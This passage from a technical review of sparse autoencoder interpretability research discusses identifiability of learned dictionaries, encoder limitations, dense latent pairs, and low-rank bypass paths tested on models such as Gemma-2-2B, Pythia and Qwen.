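With all three changes, agreement is almost perfect on the synthetic data. That comparison favours the proposal, because the true latents were often negative and the standard SAE needs a second column to represent a negative latent. On both real models, agreement is lower for the full proposal than for the standard SAE, even though the full proposal has the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining problem.

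Allowing negative latents, the simplest change, gives the best overlap on Pythia-160M, 0.631. With 40 latents active on each token, this means that two runs share about 31 of them, compared with 23 for the standard SAE. About a quarter of the latents active in one run would still be missing from the other.

The theorem guarantees near-agreement as the reconstruction error approaches zero. On Pythia-160M, the errors were between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations scaled to length 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee near-agreement for these real activations.

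### What a one-pass encoder can't compute

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard encoder as an approximation to a sparse coding problem called the LASSO. For a fixed D, the LASSO finds the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Solving it takes many steps, in which latents compete to explain the same part of x, whereas an SAE encoder makes a single pass.

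A ReLU encoder can fail to find a token's sparsest code even when that code is unique. For example, let D have three columns in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and suppose that every token is a positive multiple of one column. Each token then has a unique code with one active latent. Latent 3 should be off at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but on at (½, ½). A ReLU latent with fixed w and b is off wherever w·x + b ≤ 0. If this inequality holds at two points, it also holds halfway between them, so if latent 3 is off at (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also be off at (½, ½).

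No amount of training can fix this, even though the data determine both D and Z. The SAE can reconstruct every token perfectly with the wrong code, using latents 1 and 2 together for (½, ½), and it may never learn latent 3.

Similar columns make the problem worse because they make the right code very sensitive to x. Chaudhry and colleagues estimate this sensitivity with a formula that divides by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the active columns. For two unit columns with cosine c, that eigenvalue is 1 − |c|. At a cosine of 0.9 it is 0.1, so a small change in x can produce a much larger change in the latents. In a synthetic test with columns this similar, more than 95 percent of a TopK SAE's latents were never active at typical sparsity levels. Adding a squared penalty and adjustable l1 weights reduced the inactive share to about 41 percent.

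In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an l1 penalty on synthetic data with 64 coordinates and 256 known features, up to about eight of them active at a time. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but none of the 200 training runs recovered the whole dictionary, and only 0.4 percent of the features had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.

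The latents were 10 to 28 times denser than the true features. In every setting, more than 70 latents were active on an average token, although 64 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any activation. Doubling the training time at the best setting changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further runs with the usual minibatch training also recovered no complete dictionary. These results cover one simple SAE design on one kind of artificial data, and the TopK SAEs of Tang and colleagues did far better on their own data.

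Researchers can check whether a poor result comes from the encoder or the dictionary by running a slower solver on the SAE's learned dictionary. Nelson and colleagues did this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time and refits each time. On synthetic data with negative latents allowed, it raised the overlap between runs from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. A better solver doesn't always give more reproducible latents, especially when many codes fit almost equally well.

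### Learning L, D and Z together

None of these theorems covers the case where L, D and Z are all learned from M. A theorem for that case would need an extra assumption, because content can always be moved between L and D without changing M.

Write L = UV, and let C be any matrix with r rows and one column per latent. Then

UV + DZ = U(V − CZ) + (D + UC)Z.

The new low-rank part still has rank at most r and lies in the same subspace. Z hasn't changed, so it is just as sparse. But each dictionary column may have moved by a different vector in L's subspace. With rank 24 and 16,384 latents, C contains 393,216 numbers that the data do not determine.

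For example, let the shared direction be (1, 0) and the only dictionary column be (0, 1). A token at (5, 2) is 5 times the shared direction plus 2 times the column. If the column is (1, 1) instead, the same token is 3 times the shared direction plus 2 times the column, and every other token can be rewritten in the same way. A researcher using (0, 1) would say that the latent doesn't affect the first coordinate, while one using (1, 1) would say that it affects both coordinates equally.

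The known proofs fail when L is added. Without L, tokens with latents 1 and 2 fill a plane, which Hillar and Sommer's argument uses. With L, they fill a larger space that also contains the subspace of L, and tokens with latents 1 and 3 fill another such space. The two spaces intersect in the span of L's subspace and the direction of latent 1, so the argument determines that direction only up to adding a vector from L's subspace. Spielman, Wang and Wright's method fails even for a square D, because the combinations of rows that would otherwise isolate a sparse row of Z now also include a dense row from L.

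The certificate of Mardani and colleagues fails for another reason. It rules out every other L and Z only for a given D. The certificate is a matrix Q for which DᵀQ equals λ times the sign of Z on the support of Z and stays below λ in absolute value elsewhere. When D is also unknown, the problem is no longer convex, because D and Z are multiplied together.

An ordinary SAE avoids the exchange because its constant b must be the same for every token, while V − CZ varies with the latents. In a model with a larger L, one remedy is to require every column of D to be perpendicular to the subspace of L. This is a convention, like PCA's perpendicular axes. Penalizing the size of L or Z also selects one version, but which one depends on the penalty.

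If we know the subspace of L, we can remove it from every activation and learn the rest of D from what remains. In the example, this leaves an ordinary dictionary learning problem in 2280 dimensions, to which the existing uniqueness theorems apply. But two columns that differ mainly within the removed subspace become almost parallel, so the new dictionary can be harder to identify than the original. We also have to find the subspace first, and PCA on M would mix it with the most active dictionary columns.

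## What happens when a low-rank path is added to a sparse autoencoder?

An SAE must use latents to represent a direction that is present on nearly every token. Two experiments from 2026 added a low-rank path alongside the SAE. This path is a small linear map that carries part of each activation around the sparse code. The case for adding it depends on why dense latents arise, meaning latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

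### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense latents are a training fault. The researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had many dense latents. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

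If SAE training produced dense latents from any data, it would have produced them again. They must therefore come from something in those directions of the residual stream. But the paper suggests that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of several sparse features, and those would also disappear with their subspace.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, the paper multiplies the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, and scores each latent by its largest such product. Latents in an opposite pair score close to 1 because both cosines are close to −1. Most latents that are active on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. The two latents in a pair represent one line, with one latent for each direction along it.

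In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) proves that such pairs can be the best possible code. The proof covers data that vary along a single line, with latents that can't be negative, dictionary columns of length 1, and an l1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the reconstruction is nearly exact, so all that remains is to choose the constant b. The latents have to cover the distance from b to each data point, and the sum of these distances is smallest when b is at the median.

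Suppose five tokens have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With b at the median, 3, the latents' activations add up to 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 11, but the SAE needs two latents, one for each side of b. A single latent would need b = 1, for a total of 15. Giving the 10 a separate latent wouldn't lower the total, because a column of length 1 still needs an activation of 7 to get from 3 to 10. If the values were 0, 0, 0, 4 and 10, the median would be 0, and one latent would be enough.

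At most half the tokens lie on each side of a median, so a quantity that varies on every token appears as two latents, each active on up to half the tokens. This fits the observed range of 10 to 50 percent. Such a pair doesn't necessarily represent two separate concepts in the model. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear if the SAE keeps the latents with the largest absolute values.

The proof doesn't fully cover the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in which the 2025 paper found the pairs, because those SAEs control how many latents are active instead of penalising their sizes. The proof also takes the dense quantity as given, so it explains the pairing but not why the residual stream contains dense quantities.

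### A rank-24 path on Gemma-2-2B

Deng and colleagues trained a path of rank 24 in parallel with SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction has the form

x̂ = BAx + Df + b,

where A turns the 2304 coordinates of x into 24 numbers and B turns those into a vector of 2304 coordinates. The path has 110,592 weights and no sparsity limit. One of the two SAE designs was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. The other was Matryoshka, which also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

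The low-rank path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent. At the same sparsity, it also improved both designs' results on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one concept and checks whether this disrupts the classifier for that concept more than the classifiers for other concepts.

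Deng and colleagues then removed different parts of the activations and measured the model's loss on the next token:

| What they removed | Loss compared with the original |
|---|---|
| The part absorbed by the path | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the absorbed part | 2.9 times |

They conclude that the absorbed part is a "computational scaffold" that the model needs and that sparse dictionaries represent inefficiently. The row for 787 latents needs careful interpretation, because removing latents differs from removing a subspace. It subtracts only those latents' contributions, so every other latent whose column has a small component in the subspace still contributes to it. The result is good evidence that no small group of latents holds this content.

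Another test used questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. A classifier identified a question's topic with 98.7 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance when Deng and colleagues removed the absorbed part. Removing 2,048 latents aligned with the topics barely changed its accuracy. The fall to chance may mean that the topic information is gone, or that the deletion shifted the inputs so far that a classifier trained on normal activations no longer works. Retraining the classifier on the altered activations distinguishes between these explanations.

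Probing can also separate the benefit of a low-rank path from that of sparse coding. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which transforms activations in a different way before the SAE, makes this separation by probing the raw and transformed Gemma-2-2B activations as well as the latents. The equivalent for a low-rank path is to probe x, BAx and x − BAx separately.

### What 7.5 against 2.8 implies

Deng and colleagues describe the absorbed part as geometrically almost identical to the top 24 principal components, yet removing it increases the loss far more than removing those components does. At least three things could explain this combination.

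The average squared cosine between the two subspaces can be close to 1 even if they differ in a direction the model depends on heavily. If 23 of the 24 directions coincide and the last is perpendicular, the average is 23/24, or about 0.96.

A small tilt could also matter on tokens with massive activations. Suppose a token's activation is 1,000 along one direction, and the deleted direction is 5 degrees away from it. The deletion leaves a vector of length 1,000 × sin 5°, or about 87, almost entirely along a direction in which the original activation was zero.

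Finally, B determines the subspace the path writes to, while A determines how much it writes there. Suppose the path writes along the first axis and a token's activation is (2, 3). If A reads only the first coordinate, the path outputs (2, 0), and subtracting this leaves (0, 3). If A adds the two coordinates, the path outputs (5, 0), and subtracting this leaves (−3, 3). The model therefore receives different inputs in the two cases, even though both paths write to the same subspace.

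The size of the loss is another reason to interpret these ratios cautiously. Delisle and Tan measured a normal loss of 3.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives 8.7 nats, and by 7.5 gives 23. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of 12.5. With a similar starting loss, the model without the absorbed part would therefore do much worse than uniform guessing, because it would assign high probability to wrong tokens. The figure of 7.5 partly measures how badly the later layers malfunction on inputs unlike those in training, so it doesn't mean that the absorbed part carries 2.7 times as much information as the principal components.

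Deng and colleagues call the absorbed part "structurally identifiable" because it matches the top principal components and the outlier coordinates. This property is weaker than uniqueness. If two subspaces can be nearly identical and still have such different effects, a small angle between them doesn't establish that they are interchangeable. The same applies to the parts absorbed in two training runs, so a comparison between runs should include the effect of removing each part.

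### A path fixed before training

Delisle and Tan choose the path before they train the SAE. They compute the first principal component of the activations, which massive activations often dominate, and subtract each token's component along that direction. They train a TopK SAE on the rest, then add the component back to the SAE's output. Because the path's contribution depends only on the input, training can't shift content between the path and the dictionary. Any net output from the latents along the removed direction counts as error.

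This bypass carries one extra number per token, so for a fair comparison Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with 63 active latents plus the bypass, against 64 without it. The table gives the share of variance outside the first component that each version leaves unexplained.

| Model | 64 latents | 63 latents + bypass | 64 latents + bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.6% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
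| Gemma-2-2B | 20.8% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 20.1% |

At an equal budget, the error falls by 38 percent for Qwen but by less than 2 percent for the other three models. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen use about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that overlap with the first component. On ordinary tokens, the number is about 27 for Qwen, three for GPT-2 and one for Pythia-1.4B, so the bypass frees far more of Qwen's budget.

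The bypass also reduces the SAE's effect on the language model's loss. Replacing Qwen's activations with the standard SAE's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.115 nats. Adding the bypass, which uses an extra number, reduces this increase to 0.065 nats. For Gemma-2-2B, it reduces the increase from 0.089 to 0.084 nats. Whitening, which shrinks all the leading components, reduced Qwen's error outside the first component slightly more than the bypass did, but it more than doubled the total error.

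### How much of the agreement comes from the ranking

Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero. Delisle and Tan compared the top 50 latents between SAEs with different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. In GPT-2, the bypass raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 5.5 to 73 percent.

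Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change, so they repeated the ranking with two kinds of resampling. Marginal resampling replaces a latent's value on every token with a random draw from its own values, including zeros. Support-preserving resampling keeps the zeros and replaces each positive value with another positive one. Each cell gives the percentage shared, first without the bypass and then with it.

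| Model | Set to zero | Marginal | Support-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 → 73.0 | 4.0 → 77.5 | 83.0 → 85.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 → 83.0 | 6.0 → 76.5 | 50.5 → 90.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 → 92.0 | 0.0 → 93.5 | 27.5 → 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 → 94.5 | 8.0 → 96.5 | 96.5 → 97.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 99.5 | 52.0 → 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 → 93.5 | 73.0 → 93.5 | 90.0 → 95.5 |

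In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the gain almost disappears under support-preserving resampling. In the Pythia models and Qwen, a large gain remains, so the ranking method doesn't explain the whole gain in those models.

To see why the method matters, suppose two latents together reconstruct a signal of size a along the first component. Their decoder columns are each 80 degrees from that direction, on opposite sides, so their perpendicular parts cancel. Removing both latents gives a squared error of a², but removing only one gives 8.3a² because nothing cancels the other's perpendicular part. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many sets of latents can reconstruct such a signal exactly, and they find that models trained with different seeds use different sets. Setting latents to zero one at a time therefore puts these arbitrary latents at the top of the ranking.

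Marginal resampling has a similar effect if a latent is active on few tokens, because most draws are zero. Support-preserving resampling replaces one massive value with another. In a model where these values are nearly constant, this hardly disturbs the cancellation, which probably explains the 83 percent for GPT-2.

Researchers can get much of the improvement without retraining. When Delisle and Tan left the first position of each passage out of GPT-2's loss, the shared fraction for the standard SAEs rose from 5.5 to 70 percent. Removing from the ranking any latents that overlap with the first component gave a shared fraction of 77.5 to 96 percent across nine models. This filter also helped in a test that tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five top-ranked latents from one sentence to another. In Pythia-1.4B, the switch never succeeded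 with latents from the standard ranking, but it succeeded in 31.9 percent of cases with the filtered ranking and 37.5 percent with the bypass SAE.

Adding a low-rank path does not consistently make the whole dictionary more reproducible. Across all active latents, the shared fraction fell slightly in GPT-2, from 46.6 to 44.3 percent, but rose in Qwen, from 47.8 to 61.4 percent. An l1 penalty can also make the top-ranked latents more reproducible, because it penalizes columns more when they point away from the signal. In a separate run on GPT-2 without a low-rank path, it raised the shared fraction of the top 50 latents from 6.4 to 94.9 percent.

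### Interpret the dense part or remove it?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* favours interpreting dense latents and sorts some of them into types. In early layers, many track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others respond to content words such as nouns and verbs. In layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

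Some middle-layer latents seem to track whatever the current text is mainly about. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on a company's search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along each direction and asked a language model which of the two ideas the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judgment was uncertain in 4 percent of cases when the examples given to the judge came from the same text and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. Deng and colleagues' path is in the same layer and carries topic information, so it may be absorbing directions like these.

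Deng and colleagues, and Delisle and Tan, instead remove a dense part before interpreting the sparse one. Both add the dense part back in the reconstruction, so they don't treat it as noise, but they don't explain its individual directions. This omission matters little for a first component whose variation comes mostly from a few nearly constant massive values. It matters more if the path absorbs a direction that tracks position in a sentence, because a researcher who reads only the latents will no longer find that direction.

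The 2025 paper reports explaining fewer than half of the dense latents. It also warns that these latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the quantities the model represents, since latents that are active together can exchange content. Individual dense latents may therefore be no easier to interpret than the axes of a low-rank path.

The two approaches also differ in what they remove. In Gemma-2-2B, one pair of opposite dense latents reconstructs most of the first component, but the 2025 paper finds that the other dense latents lie mostly outside even the top five components. Removing only the first component should therefore leave most dense latents in place, whereas the rank-24 path removed up to 84 percent of them.

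### Why joint training doesn't settle the boundary

When a low-rank path and a dictionary train together, the training loss does not favor one split between them over another with the same sum and the same active latents.

The sparsity limit does favor moving some features into the low-rank path, depending on how many latents they would otherwise use. Suppose the SAE may use 40 latents per token on average, and 24 features are each active on 30 percent of tokens. Together they use an average of 7.2 latents per token, so moving them into the path frees 18 percent of the limit for other features. Training may therefore move them even if each is an ordinary feature that is absent from most tokens. The path then also carries a little of whatever else lies along those directions, and the dictionary has to correct for it.

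The dictionary can also represent the dense directions that the low-rank path would handle. It can represent 24 of them with 24 pairs of opposite latents, at most one of which is active per pair on any token. The path is very useful if the sparsity limit is 40 active latents, because these pairs could leave only 16 for everything else, but it helps little if the limit is 640, which would leave 616. Changing the sparsity limit can therefore change how the same activations are divided between the path and the dictionary.

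A fall in the number of dense latents is weak evidence about the model, because a free path of rank 24 can replace up to 48 of them whether they represent inherently dense quantities or merely frequent features. Better probing scores are stronger evidence that the remaining latents are more useful, but they don't establish that the boundary between the sparse and low-rank parts is in the right place.

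Delisle and Tan's experiments also suggest that a path and an equivalent latent behave differently in training. When they fixed one GPT-2 latent along the first component, the error outside that component rose from 14.9 to 17.4 percent, while the path lowered it to 14.4. Fixing the path in advance makes the boundary between the sparse and low-rank parts reproducible, but the user chooses that boundary. Rank one is a natural choice when one component dominates, as it does in the middle of Pythia-1.4B. There, the path raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 8 to 92 percent. In the last layer, the first component holds only 11 percent of the variance, and the fraction was already 96 percent without a path.

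### Does the structure belong to the data or the model?

A low-rank part found in activations may reflect the choice of texts more than the model's computation. Suppose half the tokens come from computer code and half from novels, and the average activations of the two halves are 10 units apart. This difference alone creates a variance of 25 along the direction between the two averages. If the variance in every other direction is about 1, PCA will return that direction as the first component, even if no later layer uses it.

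The same concern applies to dictionaries. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. For example, no latent may be active only when another one is. In an SAE trained on web text at layer 8 of GPT-2, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the pairwise version of these conditions on web text, and none did on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The dictionary fitted its training texts, so the same model could need a different one for other texts.

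A model has to represent its data to predict it, so a pattern in the activations can belong to both the model and the data. If a component appears only after training, as the dominant one in Pythia-160M does, the texts alone can't have produced it. Refitting the split on different texts can also help separate the two, because a direction that comes only from the mixture of documents should change with the mixture.

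Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. The 2025 paper ablates dense latents in layer 25 that lie largely in directions with almost no direct effect on next-token scores. The activation of one pair of these latents closely follows how uncertain the model's prediction is, and deleting the pair's direction makes the model more certain. Holding the normalisation scale fixed makes this effect much smaller. This fits a mechanism in which the direction makes the activation vector longer, the normalisation divides by that length, and all the scores move closer together. An analysis of the activations alone could have found the direction and its correlation with uncertainty, but could not have shown that the model uses it to control uncertainty.

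Ablating latents one at a time can also mislead. Delisle and Tan split the contributions of Qwen's top 50 latents into a part along the first component and a part perpendicular to it. When they ablated each latent separately, removing the parts along the component raised the loss by 0.28 nats in total, and removing the perpendicular parts raised it by 5.07. When they ablated all 50 latents together, the increases were 4.43 and 1.98 nats, respectively. The separate tests mostly measured the effect of breaking cancellations inside the SAE, while the joint test showed how much the model depends on the first component.
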